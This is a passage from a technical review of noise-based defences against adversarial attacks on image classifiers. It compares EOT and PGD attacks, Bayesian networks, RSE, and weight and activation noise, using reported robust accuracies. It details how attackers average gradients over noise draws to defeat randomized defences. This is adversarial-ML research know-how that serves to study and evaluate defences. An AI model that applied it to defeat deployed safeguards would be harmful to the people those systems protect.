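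Real networks aren't linear, so Däubener and Fischer also allow the gradient to change by up to $L$ per unit of distance. The prediction then survives if

$$m_I(x)>\Big(\|\nabla m_I\|_2\cos\alpha+\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2\Big)\|\delta\|_2$$

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. (They define $L$ for the score of a single class. The margin is a difference of two scores, so strictly its constant can be twice as large.)

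They checked both conditions on 100 Fashion-MNIST images, using a network with random weights. For small perturbations, the linear condition predicted robust accuracy well. The smooth condition was too loose to be useful because extra noise on the input guaranteed only that $L$ was at most 20. Since the margin between two probabilities is at most 1, the condition usually fails for attacks longer than about 0.3, and their main Fashion-MNIST experiments used attacks of length 1.5.

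From this analysis, Däubener and Fischer concluded that an attack gets stronger as the attacker uses more draws, but that no number of draws removes the effect of the noise entirely. They also concluded that the number of draws the defender uses makes no difference, and that a network is harder to attack if its gradients vary more between draws or their mean is shorter.

### More draws for the attacker

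An invented example shows how much averaging helps. Let the mean gradient of the margin have length 1, and let the variance of single-draw gradients, added up over all pixel values, be 9. Averaging over $S$ draws leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the variance to $9/S$. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the remaining noise is nearly at right angles to the mean gradient, so the averaged gradient has a length of about $\sqrt{1+9/S}$, and only a length of 1 points the right way. A unit step along it lowers the expected margin by about

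$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9/S}}$$

This is 0.32 for one draw, 0.86 for 25 and 0.96 for 100, and it approaches 1 as the number of draws grows. An attacker who uses a single draw would need a perturbation about three times as long to do the same damage as one who knows the mean gradient.

PGD already does some of this averaging because it uses a new draw at every step. In the example, suppose the attacker takes 25 equal steps, each along the gradient from one draw, and the mean gradient stays about the same throughout. The useful parts of the steps add up while the random parts mostly cancel, so the total perturbation is as well aligned with the mean gradient as a single step along an average of 25 gradients. PGD with many small steps can therefore get much of the benefit of EOT.

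Däubener and Fischer's measurements follow this pattern. In one test on CIFAR-100, they added randomness to the last-layer weights of an adversarially trained network. Under an $L_\infty$ attack with a stated budget of 8/225, presumably a misprint for 8/255, robust accuracy was 48.0% when the attacker used one draw, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. The average cosine of the angle rose from 0.20 to 0.27. In their other experiments, PGD with 100 steps also became stronger with more draws per step, so averaging across steps had not removed all of the misdirection.

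### More draws for the defender

One might expect a defender who averages over many draws to be easier to attack, because the averaged network is more predictable. But the attacker's direction is independent of the defender's draws, so the expected change in the margin is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla m_I\cdot\delta\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla m_I\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\delta]$$

The mean of $\nabla m_I$ is the same whether the defender uses one draw or a hundred. In the example, suppose the attacker knows this mean gradient exactly. If the defender predicts from a single draw, the defender's gradient has a length of about 3.2 and a cosine of about 0.32 with the mean gradient. If the defender averages over very many draws, the length and the cosine are both 1. In both cases, a unit step against the mean gradient lowers the expected margin by 1.

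The same calculation weakens the conclusion that an attacker can never remove the effect of noise. The angle stays above zero if the defender uses few draws, but the longer gradient cancels its effect on the average margin. Däubener and Fischer suggest that this angle may explain why, as the attack takes more steps, networks trained with PNI level off at a higher robust accuracy than deterministic ones. By their own derivation, however, the angle gives no protection on average, so the higher plateau more likely comes from larger margins, shorter mean gradients or a stalled attack.

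The margin still varies randomly around its expected value. Suppose an attack leaves an image with an expected margin of −0.1, and the standard deviation between draws is 0.2. A single-draw prediction is right 31% of the time, while a prediction averaged over 25 draws is right 0.6% of the time. If the expected margin is +0.1 instead, the figures are 69% and 99.4%. Averaging therefore makes the outcome for each image more certain, but the gains and losses in accuracy can cancel across many images.

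In 2022 experiments, Däubener and Fischer computed one-step attacks on 100 noise draws and varied the number of test draws from 1 to 100. Robust accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for five of the six networks. For example, it fell from 47.2% to 47.0% for a CIFAR-10 network that randomly switches off activations (dropout), against $L_2$ attacks of length 0.3. The exception was a Fashion-MNIST network with very variable predictions. Its robust accuracy rose from 44.7% to 48.0%, but its clean accuracy also rose from 79.2% to 85.7%.

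Variation between noise draws helps an attacker who can try again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network which classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ on each try does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. If $p$ is 69%, the probability of ten correct classifications in a row is only about 2%. A deterministic network gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the same image doesn't help the attacker. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should target the expected classifier, which is deterministic even though each draw is random, and that attackers need enough draws to approximate it well.

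### Do variable gradients mean robustness?

The exceptional network above, an "infinite mixture", is also the best evidence that variable gradients help. Däubener and Fischer compared it with a Bayesian network of the same architecture. With 100 draws on each side, robust accuracy against attacks of length 1.5 was 48.0% for the infinite mixture and 36.5% for the Bayesian network. The reported gradient variance, summed over the 784 pixels, was about 28 times the squared length of the mean gradient in the infinite mixture and about 3 times in the Bayesian network. By the formula in the invented example, one draw would give the attacker 18% of the full effect on the infinite mixture and 51% on the Bayesian network. With 100 draws, these figures rise to 88% and 99%.

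So misdirection could explain some of the gap that remained at 100 draws, but it wasn't the only cause. The networks' probabilities were often so extreme that the loss gave a poor gradient. An attack on the raw scores did better against the infinite mixture, though not against the Bayesian network, so part of the infinite mixture's apparent robustness was due to the weakness of the original attack.

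The CIFAR-10 dropout networks are harder to interpret because raising the dropout probability from 0.3 to 0.6 both increased robust accuracy from 42.8% to 47.0% and shortened the mean gradient by 16%. A shorter mean gradient hinders even an attacker with unlimited draws, while a more variable gradient mostly increases the computation an attack needs.

### Many random defences are not random enough

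If misdirection is strong, plain PGD should fail where EOT succeeds. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested this on defences that earlier attackers had broken with EOT. They turned off EOT's averaging and, in most cases, let PGD take more or smaller steps. Across five defences, the attacks without EOT succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, compared with 100% for the attacks with it.

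The most relevant of these results here is the one for activation pruning, which randomly sets some activations inside the network to zero. The earlier attack averaged 10 draws at each of 500 steps, or 5,000 gradients per image. Gao and colleagues used only one draw at each of 500 steps, and their attack still succeeded every time. Plain PGD's implicit averaging across steps was enough to overcome this noise inside the network.

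EOT does help when there is more noise. On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues attacked a network with Gaussian input noise of scale 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and tried to force a wrong class chosen in advance. They used 1,000 gradients per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 34.8% of images with 1,000 steps of one noise draw each, and on 40.3% with 100 steps of ten draws each. The gain is modest because the one-draw attack was already averaging over the noise across its steps.

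### Training a network to ignore its noise

Adding more noise lowers accuracy on clean images unless the network learns to cope with it, and Gao and colleagues argue that this learning undoes the defence. If a network gives the same answer for every noise draw, on attacked images as well as clean ones, the noise has no effect on predictions and the attacker can ignore it.

They illustrate this with one number $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean +1 or −1 depending on the class. The best classifier uses the sign of $x$. The defence adds noise with mean 1, which shifts and blurs the data. Retraining then moves the decision boundary to match the shift, and a majority vote over many draws removes the blur. The table shows the results for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move $x$ by 0.5.

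| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. By this measure, noise helps at first, but the benefit disappears as the classifier learns to ignore the noise. They prove that this trade-off is strict in their setting. Measured over all inputs, however, robust accuracy in this example is never higher with noise than without it. The noise seems to help only because it makes the classifier fail on many inputs before the attack.

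Their experiments on real images used a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a budget of 8/255 and a majority vote over 500 predictions. The BaRT defence applied up to six random transformations to each image. After the model was fine-tuned on transformed images, its clean accuracy rose above 90%, and attacks succeeded nearly every time. With Gaussian input noise of scale 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a chosen class almost always failed before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often after it.

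This is consistent with Däubener and Fischer's geometric analysis. If training reduced the gradient variance in the invented example from 9 to 1 and left the mean gradient unchanged, an attack step computed on one noise draw would have 0.71 of the full effect instead of 0.32.

If no noise draw changes the network's answer, the noise can't protect it, whether the noise is added to the input, the weights or the activations. However, the theorem covers only the one-dimensional setting above, and the fine-tuning experiments cover only changes to the input. Noise on weights or activations may be harder for a network to learn to ignore, and a network can stay accurate on clean images while its answers to attacked images still vary from draw to draw.

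The argument also covers only the effect of noise at test time. Training with noise can make the network less sensitive to small perturbations, and adversarial training can make its weights more robust. Neither benefit depends on the attacker being unable to predict the noise, so robustness that comes from training should mostly remain when the defender holds the noise fixed.

Lucas and colleagues tested this in 2023 on DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a CIFAR-10 image and then removes it with an image-generating network. Robust accuracy under one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with the same noise every time. Most of the robustness therefore came from the cleaning, but the 21-point drop is about what one would expect if fresh noise had been misdirecting the attack. Alternating between three fixed noise patterns brought accuracy back to 88%. *On Adaptive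 Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes more generally that randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't rely on it in a principled way.

### Bayesian networks whose gradients cancel

EOT works because the gradients from different noise draws average to a useful attack direction. If they cancelled completely, their average would give the attacker no direction. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that this cancellation happens in an idealised kind of Bayesian neural network.

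A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, which gives higher probability to weights that fit the training data. It predicts by averaging the outputs of networks drawn from the posterior, so it is in effect a network with weight noise whose distribution is determined by training.

The argument assumes unlimited training data and an infinitely wide network. It also assumes that the images lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values, and that every network in the posterior has zero loss everywhere on that surface. The loss then can't change along the surface, so its gradient must be perpendicular to the surface. The training data don't constrain what a network does off the surface, so for every network there is another that agrees with it on all real images but has the opposite gradient. If the prior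 distribution doesn't favour either network, they have equal posterior probability and their gradients cancel when averaged.

Such pairs don't quite prove that the whole average is zero. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the earlier paper, describes the earlier result as a conjecture and proves a version of it for data on a flat subspace. In the infinite-width limit, a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, whose average prediction depends on how similar an image is to each training image. A tiny step at right angles to the subspace leaves these similarities unchanged to first order, so the expected gradient in that direction is zero. The gradients of individual networks don't vanish, and each can still be vulnerable.

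Even in the limit, this result is weaker than a certificate. It concerns the gradient at points on the data surface, whereas PGD usually starts from a random point nearby. A zero gradient at one point also doesn't rule out an adversarial example some distance away. Finally, photographs are unlikely to lie on a flat subspace.

The result also does not extend to ordinary weight noise. If a designer adds small Gaussian noise to one trained network, the gradients cluster around that network's original gradient, and nothing makes them cancel. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that averaging over an arbitrary distribution of weights is not enough.

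### The tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

In 2020, Carbone and colleagues tested finite networks whose weights they sampled either with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that approximates the posterior closely, or with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution. They attacked 500 images, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging gradients over 250 draws of the weights. On MNIST, the HMC network had a robust accuracy of 96.0% under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD. Moving every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random lowered accuracy more than either attack did, to 85.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, the HMC network's accuracy was 84.8% under FGSM, 82.6% under PGD and 81.2% under the random change.

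Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. It is equally a sign that the attacks weren't working, because an effective attack should do better than random changes of the same size.

The 2022 version reported lower figures for a smaller network. On MNIST with the same budget, robust accuracy under PGD was 86.4% with HMC, 50.8% with variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. Bortolussi and colleagues also found that Bayesian networks resisted ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient using only the network's outputs. Because ZOO still relies on a gradient estimate, it is not a fully independent check on a defence whose gradients may be misleading.

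In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind the 2020 results and found several errors. The code applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, twice. Very large scores caused numerical problems that set many gradients to zero. The attack also averaged the gradients of the separate losses, whereas the defender averages the predictions.

Suppose, for example, that there are two classes and the correct one has a probability of 0.01 under one noise draw and 0.6 under another. An attack on the average loss gives 71% of its weight to the first draw, under which the model already misclassifies the input. An attack on the loss of the average prediction gives that draw only 4% and puts most of its weight on the second, under which the model is still correct.

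After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, the HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD was 2.19%, compared with the reported 97.0%. For variational inference, it was 0.07%, compared with 93.8%. The old and new figures may not be strictly comparable, because Feng and colleagues' standard budget for MNIST is 0.3, not 0.1. But they also compared Bayesian and ordinary networks under identical attacks, and the Bayesian networks' advantage disappeared in that comparison too.

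On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, three kinds of Bayesian network had robust accuracies of 26% to 44% under one-step FGSM, compared with 24% for a deterministic network. Under 40-step PGD with 10 draws per step, the Bayesian networks' accuracies fell to between 4.2% and 5.3%, and the deterministic network's fell to 4.7%. This is consistent with the randomness having mainly misdirected the weaker attack.

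Feng and colleagues accept the mathematics of the infinite limit but dispute that it explains anything about the finite networks people have trained. Some later work treats robustness as something Bayesian networks have to learn. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains them on attacked images and includes Feng and colleagues' attack among its tests. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacks the network's uncertainty instead of its answer. On MNIST, small perturbations made a variational network so uncertain about ordinary digits that its uncertainty was nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images.

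## Experiments with noise alone: when it is added and where

Adding noise during training may make a network's weights more robust, while fresh noise at test time may mislead the attacker. These effects are easier to separate in networks trained without adversarial training, which also changes the weights. Researchers have compared networks with noise during training only, at test time only and at both stages, and have also varied which layers receive the noise.

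### RSE with the noise switched on and off

RSE places a noise layer before every convolution. Liu and colleagues settled on a noise scale of 0.2 for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 0.1 for the activations inside the network.

At each training step, the algorithm draws new noise for every layer, runs training images through the noisy network and updates the weights with the gradient of the resulting loss. To classify a test image, it runs the network $n$ times with new noise each time, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class with the largest total. This imitates a large ensemble, a group of networks that predict jointly, but stores only one set of weights. Liu and colleagues estimate that 100 copies of AlexNet, an early image network, would take up 24 gigabytes, compared with 240 megabytes for one copy.

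A 2018 experiment tested when to add noise, using CIFAR-10 and VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. The attack was Carlini and Wagner's (C&W), with an objective adapted to the noise. When noise was added to an ordinary network only at test time, the network classified about 20% of clean images correctly, compared with about 92% without noise. Its weights had been trained without noise, and the errors from each layer carried into the next.

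A network trained with noise but tested without it was less accurate under weak attacks than full RSE, which also adds noise at test time. Liu and colleagues concluded that averaging predictions over many noisy networks at test time is crucial. But noise at test time also makes the attacker's gradients random, and this comparison doesn't show which effect helped.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of averaging by using a noisy network in both conditions. Under weaker attacks, predictions averaged over 50 draws were about 8 percentage points more accurate than single-draw predictions. Once the attacks changed images by more than about 0.93 in $L_2$ length, averaging reduced accuracy. We would expect this reversal if averaging makes the outcome for each image more certain, since it would then help when most draws give the right answer and hurt when most give a wrong one. For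 this reason, Dziedzic and Krishnan argue that averaging is not a proper way to gain robustness.

On clean images, accuracy levelled off at about 10 draws, and sooner with less noise. RSE therefore needs roughly ten times as much computation per prediction as an ordinary network.

A larger constant $c$ in the C&W attack gives more weight to fooling the network and less to keeping the change to the image small. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 as $c$ increases. It includes an older defence that caps the activations and adds Gaussian noise of scale 0.05 to the image during training only.

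| Defence | $c=0.01$ | $c=0.03$ | $c=0.06$ | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 8.9% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Image noise in training, capped activations | 75.1% | 47.9% | 30.9% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| RSE | 90.0% | 86.1% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 34.8% |

The network trained on noisy images is deterministic at test time, so random gradients can't explain its advantage over the undefended network. Its weights may be more robust, but capped activations can also weaken the gradients that the attack needs.

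The same $c$ leads to larger changes on some networks than on others, so these figures are not robust accuracies at a fixed perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues also compared networks at the same average $L_2$ distortion of 0.21. At that distortion, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images against the undefended network and on about 20% against RSE.

Even this comparison may overstate RSE's robustness. Like the FAB attack, C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so it tends to leave the image close to a class boundary, where new noise can easily restore the right answer. PGD does not minimise the change, and when Dziedzic and Krishnan averaged its gradients over 10 noise draws, RSE's accuracy was about 10% lower than under plain PGD.

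Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of noise, from none up to their standard setting. More noise helped against strong attacks but lowered accuracy under the weakest ones, which barely change the image.

### What remains when the noise is removed

The most direct evidence that noisy training improves the weights comes from speech recognition. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise which of 793 words someone says in the middle of a two-second clip. The first stage of each network splits the sound into frequency bands, as the inner ear does. The researchers added Gaussian noise to this stage's output before passing it to a standard 50-layer network.

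The attack on the sound wave used PGD and averaged eight gradients at each step. A network trained with noise, but attacked and tested without it, was significantly more robust than one trained without it. The network is deterministic once the noise is removed, so the attacker's gradients were exact and the gain must have come from the weights. An earlier ImageNet network, with noise added after a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, had shown the same pattern.

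Keeping the noise on during the attack and the test made the speech network even more robust. This extra gain is harder to interpret because using eight gradients per step reduces the misdirection but may not remove it, especially if the gradients vary a lot between draws.

Dapello and colleagues also looked for how test-time noise could give real protection. If the noise moves the activations further than the attack does, the later layers may be unable to tell an attacked image from a clean one. To test this on CIFAR-10, they used a network whose first stage used fixed filters and added Gaussian noise. They took 1,000 samples for each of 20 images and trained a linear classifier to separate the noisy activations of clean images from those of attacked ones.

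Under small attacks, the two sets of activations overlapped so much that the linear classifier often failed. Larger attacks moved the activations out of the overlap. More noise concealed larger attacks, but it also made different classes harder to separate and lowered clean accuracy. Its effect on robust accuracy depended on the size of the attack. Certificates for smoothed classifiers rely on a similar overlap, but a linear classifier's failure is much weaker evidence than a proof, because the later layers of a network are not linear.

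Some kinds of noisy training don't improve robustness. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018), Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which switches off activations at random. These networks were no more robust to FGSM than an ordinary network, whether or not dropout stayed on at test time. Dhillon and colleagues suspected that dropout training teaches the network to compute much the same function whichever activations are missing. Gao and colleagues later made this argument about random defences in general.

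### Noise added to a finished network

Noise added only at test time can look very effective if the attacker ignores it. Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with PGD and C&W, which reduced its accuracy from 93.6% to zero. Adding noise to the attacked images restored accuracy to about 85%. The noise was small compared with RSE's, so the network could tolerate it without retraining.

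Deterministic distortions such as compressing the image worked about as well as random noise, so randomness was not the reason for this recovery. Dziedzic and Krishnan had tuned the attacks to make the smallest possible changes, which left the images just across a class boundary, where almost any disturbance of the right size could move them back.

The protection weakened when the attacker adapted to the noise. When the defender used Gaussian noise of scale 0.03, a C&W attack that took one step to adapt to it left 51.5% accuracy. Images prepared against heavier-tailed Laplace noise left only 23.8% accuracy against the same Gaussian defence, so the attacker didn't need to know which noise the defender used. With an unlimited number of adaptive steps, Dziedzic and Krishnan reduced the accuracy to zero.

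In 2019, Potdevin and colleagues compared adding noise to the image with adding it to the weights, using VGG-19 on about 35,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They added noise only at test time and prepared six kinds of attack against the noise-free network. They kept the noise small enough that the network still classified at least 98% or 99% of the clean images correctly. Image noise did best overall on their measures of accuracy, robustness and computation.

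They also tried weight noise proportional to the size of each weight, which avoids the problem that noise of one fixed scale can swamp small weights while barely affecting large ones. With a single draw, the noise could reach 5% of each weight while the network still classified at least 98% of the clean images correctly. Combining the predictions from 63 draws raised this limit to 11%. Only these large ensembles approached the results of image noise, and they required far more computation.

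The attacker didn't know about the noise in any of these tests, so the results only show which kind of noise best undoes a perturbation aimed at the original network. Image noise may be no harder to overcome than weight noise for an attacker who accounts for the noise.

### A null result for noisy weights and activations

Dhillon and colleagues tested weight noise against an attacker who knew about it. They added Gaussian noise of a fixed scale to every weight of an already trained 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with 89.8% clean accuracy. They attacked the noisy network with FGSM, using gradients averaged over noise draws, and averaged the network's outputs over several runs.

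The original network's accuracy fell to 66.3% when FGSM changed each pixel value by one step on the scale from 0 to 255, and to 56.4% with two steps. Adding weight noise did not significantly improve these accuracies at any noise level tested. With little noise, the network behaved almost exactly like the original, and with more noise, its accuracy under attack fell.

Adding Gaussian noise to the activations did no better, and accuracy dropped quickly as the noise scale or attack strength increased. Dhillon and colleagues also multiplied the weights or activations by random factors close to 1, which did not improve robustness either.

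This null result is more convincing because FGSM is a weak attack, and weak attacks tend to overstate robustness. A defence that provides no robustness against FGSM is unlikely to provide any against a well-aimed PGD attack. However, the result applies only to networks that were not trained with the noise.

Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning, which switches off activations at random but is more likely to keep the large ones. It seemed to succeed where Gaussian noise failed. A network with this pruning had 76.7% accuracy under an attack with many steps and a budget of 4/255, even though the attacker averaged 10 gradients at each step.

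But attacks prepared on the original, unpruned network reduced the accuracy further, to 50.8%. An attack should work best when it is prepared on the network it targets. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the result to noisier gradients from the pruned network. This means the attack prepared on the pruned network was failing to find adversarial examples that existed, and later attackers broke the defence completely.

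### How much weight noise a network can tolerate

In 2020, Dziedzic and Krishnan added weight noise to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with and without noisy training, and attacked it with C&W. At a noise scale of 0.01, clean accuracy barely changed, but robustness didn't improve. At 0.02, adding noise only at test time reduced clean accuracy to chance, and training with the noise restored it. Training with noise at a scale of 0.07 made the network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy.

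The size of the weights helps explain the narrow gap between harmless and ruinous noise. In the widest layers of VGG-16, each output is a sum of 4,608 products. A common initialization gives the weights in such a layer a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/4608}\approx0.02$. If the trained weights are of similar size, noise of scale 0.02 is as large as the weights. Dziedzic and Krishnan found, as a rule of thumb, that a network needs to be trained with noise once the noise reaches about the standard deviation of the values it perturbs.

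A network trained with noise of scale 0.07 may have learned larger weights, which would make the noise matter less, so the scale alone doesn't show how much the noise disturbs the trained network. The noise was also still present at test time, so we can't tell whether the gain under C&W came from more robust weights or a less accurate attack.

Weight noise also occurs in some hardware without anyone adding it. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) studies chips that store weights as physical quantities and compute with them directly. Setting the weights introduces errors once, and reading them during operation introduces new ones. The chip it tested was more robust than a digital processor to PGD and to OnePixel, an attack that changes a single pixel, even when the attacks ran on the chip itself.

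One-off errors alter the weights once and then leave them fixed, so an attacker with access to the same chip can learn to exploit the altered weights. Errors that vary each time the weights are read can also misdirect the attack, as artificial weight noise does. An attacker who runs PGD on the chip gets gradients that include this noise, but PGD alone does not average it out.

### Noise before the first layer, inside the network or both

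RSE adds noise in many places. In 2020, Dziedzic and Krishnan tested whether it needs all of them. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with four arrangements of activation noise and attacked the networks with the version of C&W that Liu and colleagues adapted to RSE.

| Arrangement | Noise scale on the image | Noise scale in the inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 0.2 | 0 |
| First layer only, more noise | 0.3 | 0 |
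| Inner layers only | 0 | 0.1 |
| All layers | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Noise in all layers gave the highest robustness, but this arrangement also contains the most noise in total, so the advantage might have come from the amount of noise instead of its position. The network with image noise of 0.3 is partial evidence against this, because the extra noise on the image did not make up for the lack of noise in the inner layers. Noise in the inner layers alone was tested only at a scale of 0.1, so a larger scale might have narrowed the gap.

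The type of noise mattered little. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise gave RSE about the same robustness.

Adding noise to the activations in all layers also made networks significantly more robust to the C&W attack than adding noise to the weights did. Dziedzic and Krishnan offer two explanations. One is that a network has about ten times as many activations as weights, so activation noise introduces more random numbers. The other is that the activations vary about ten times as much as the weights, so the network can tolerate more noise on them.

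For a single CIFAR-10 image, VGG-16 has far fewer activations than weights. In its standard form, the network has about 14.7 million convolutional weights, but only about 185,000 values enter the convolutions. Activations outnumber weights in the first two layers, but the last convolution has about 2.4 million weights and only 2,048 inputs. Over a large batch, activations can outnumber weights in total because each image has its own, but the noise on other images neither helps nor hinders an attacker who works on one image.

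The difference in size explains why the tolerable noise scales differ, but not why one kind of noise gives more robustness. Suppose a neuron has $n$ inputs of typical size $a$ and weights of typical size $w$, and the noise is a fraction $r$ of the values it perturbs. Noise on the inputs then gives the output a standard deviation of

$$(ra)\times\sqrt{n}\,w=r\sqrt{n}\,aw$$

Noise on the weights gives

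$$(rw)\times\sqrt{n}\,a=r\sqrt{n}\,aw$$

Noise of the same relative size produces the same output standard deviation whether it is added to a neuron's weights or its inputs. For example, with weights (0.5, −0.25, 1) and inputs (2, 4, 1), adding noise of 10% of the typical size to either set gives an output standard deviation of 0.30.

A better explanation may be that averaging over positions cancels most activation noise but not weight noise, which is the same at every position. For the same disturbance at each position, weight noise would then reduce clean accuracy more than activation noise would, so the designer could use less of it. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require comparing the two kinds of noise at equal clean accuracy. But Dziedzic and Krishnan compared RSE at its recommended scales with weight noise at a few hand-picked scales.

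### A single noisy layer near the input

Adding noise to one layer tests the effect of noise position more cleanly than RSE does. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) replaced some activations with random values instead of adding noise to all of them. Each activation keeps its value with probability $p$ and otherwise takes a random value between the layer's smallest and largest activations across the batch.

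Ge and colleagues used random spiking only once, after the first convolution. Clean accuracy fell when they moved it deeper into the network. They suggest that deeper placement interrupts the training of more layers, because a replaced activation passes no gradient back to the layers before it. They also suggest that noise near the output leaves fewer layers that can learn to compensate for it.

On CIFAR-10, random spiking raised the clean error from 4.4% to 5.6%, with predictions averaged over 10 draws. The average $L_2$ change needed for a white-box C&W attack to produce a chosen wrong class rose from 0.17 to 0.32 with random spiking but stayed at 0.17 with dropout. Random spiking also raised this distance on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.12 to 0.31, but not on MNIST, where it was 2.12 for the ordinary network and 2.06 with random spiking.

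Ge and colleagues also required each adversarial example to fool eight separately trained networks at once. On CIFAR-10, the average change to an image was then 0.25 for ordinary networks and 0.49 for those with random spiking, so the advantage did not depend on one training run. These figures measure how much the attacks changed images to succeed, so they don't show how many images would still be classified correctly if the change were capped at a fixed size.

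Predictions from networks with random spiking were also unusually stable when Ge and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images. With noise of $L_2$ length 2.5, 83% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 70% or less for most other defences. This confirms that the training worked as intended, but it is much easier to make a network resist random changes than an attack.

### Moving correlated noise through the layers

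In June 2026, Preble and colleagues tested different positions by adding noise to the activations of one layer at a time. Their small Fashion-MNIST network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Noise in the convolutional layers always worked better than noise in the fully connected ones. Under AutoPGD, noise worked best in the first two convolutional layers.

Which of the two was better depended on the shape of the noise. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoPGD with an attack strength of 0.10. The noise had the same average variance per activation in every case.

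| Shape of the noise | First convolution | Second convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in every direction | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Different scale for each activation, no correlations | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Full covariance of the changes caused by attacks | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The best result in the table comes from uncorrelated noise at the first convolution. Gaussian noise of scale 0.45 on the image did about as well as correlated noise against weak and moderate attacks, but correlated noise did better against strong ones. Combining correlated noise with image noise of scale 0.25 did better than either alone. Larger amounts of noise significantly reduced clean accuracy.

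Preble and colleagues retrained only the layers after the noisy one, so they retrained five layers when the noise was at the first convolution but only one when it was at the fifth layer. Early noise may therefore have worked better partly because more of the network could adapt to it.

Early noise can also misdirect a gradient attack in ways that late noise can't. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) presents a defence at the opposite end of the network. It adds noise $z$ to the activations $f(x)$ just before the final linear layer:

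$$h(x)=W\big(f(x)+z\big)+b,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$$

Training learns to align the final layer's weights with the covariance $\Sigma$ of the noise. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights for two classes. The gradient of the difference between their scores is

$$\nabla_x(h_1-h_2)=J_f(x)^{\top}(w_1-w_2)$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. The noise has dropped out, so this gradient is the same for every draw. With only two classes, the sign of the loss gradient is the same for every draw too, and PGD moves exactly as it would without noise. With more classes, the noise can change which wrong class the loss emphasises, but not the direction towards any particular class.

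Noise added near the input passes through many nonlinear layers, and the gradient can change with each draw. An attack that uses one draw per step may therefore have a less accurate gradient when noise is added early than when it is added late, even if the weights are equally robust. Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over noise draws, so this inaccuracy could explain some of the advantage of early noise in their tests.

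The experiments included Square Attack, which uses no gradients. At an attack strength of 0.16, with noise at the second convolution, accuracy under AutoPGD was 0.33 with correlated (full-covariance) noise, 0.04 with equal noise and zero without noise. Under Square Attack, it was 0.75, 0.59 and 0.06. The benefit of correlated noise over equal noise was smaller under Square Attack, and it appeared only when the attacks were strong.

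We would expect this if correlated noise works partly by disrupting gradients. But a new noise draw can also cause Square Attack to keep a change that didn't help or reject one that did. High accuracy under Square Attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker averages over many runs, as Croce and Hein do.

Preble and colleagues also tried the method on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and processes them together. They added noise after its first main block and attacked the network with PGD at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. At the best noise strength for each budget, noise with full covariance gave significantly higher robust accuracy than the simpler kinds over four training runs. They did not test noise in other blocks, so the evidence for adding it in early layers comes from the small Fashion-MNIST network.

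## Noise levels learned during adversarial training

Noise scales are hard to set by hand, as Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests of weight noise showed. A network can instead learn a scale for each layer, but ordinary training drives the scales towards zero because noise makes the training images harder to classify. PNI relies on adversarial training to keep the noise, and later methods add explicit pressure or limits.

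### How PNI sets its noise

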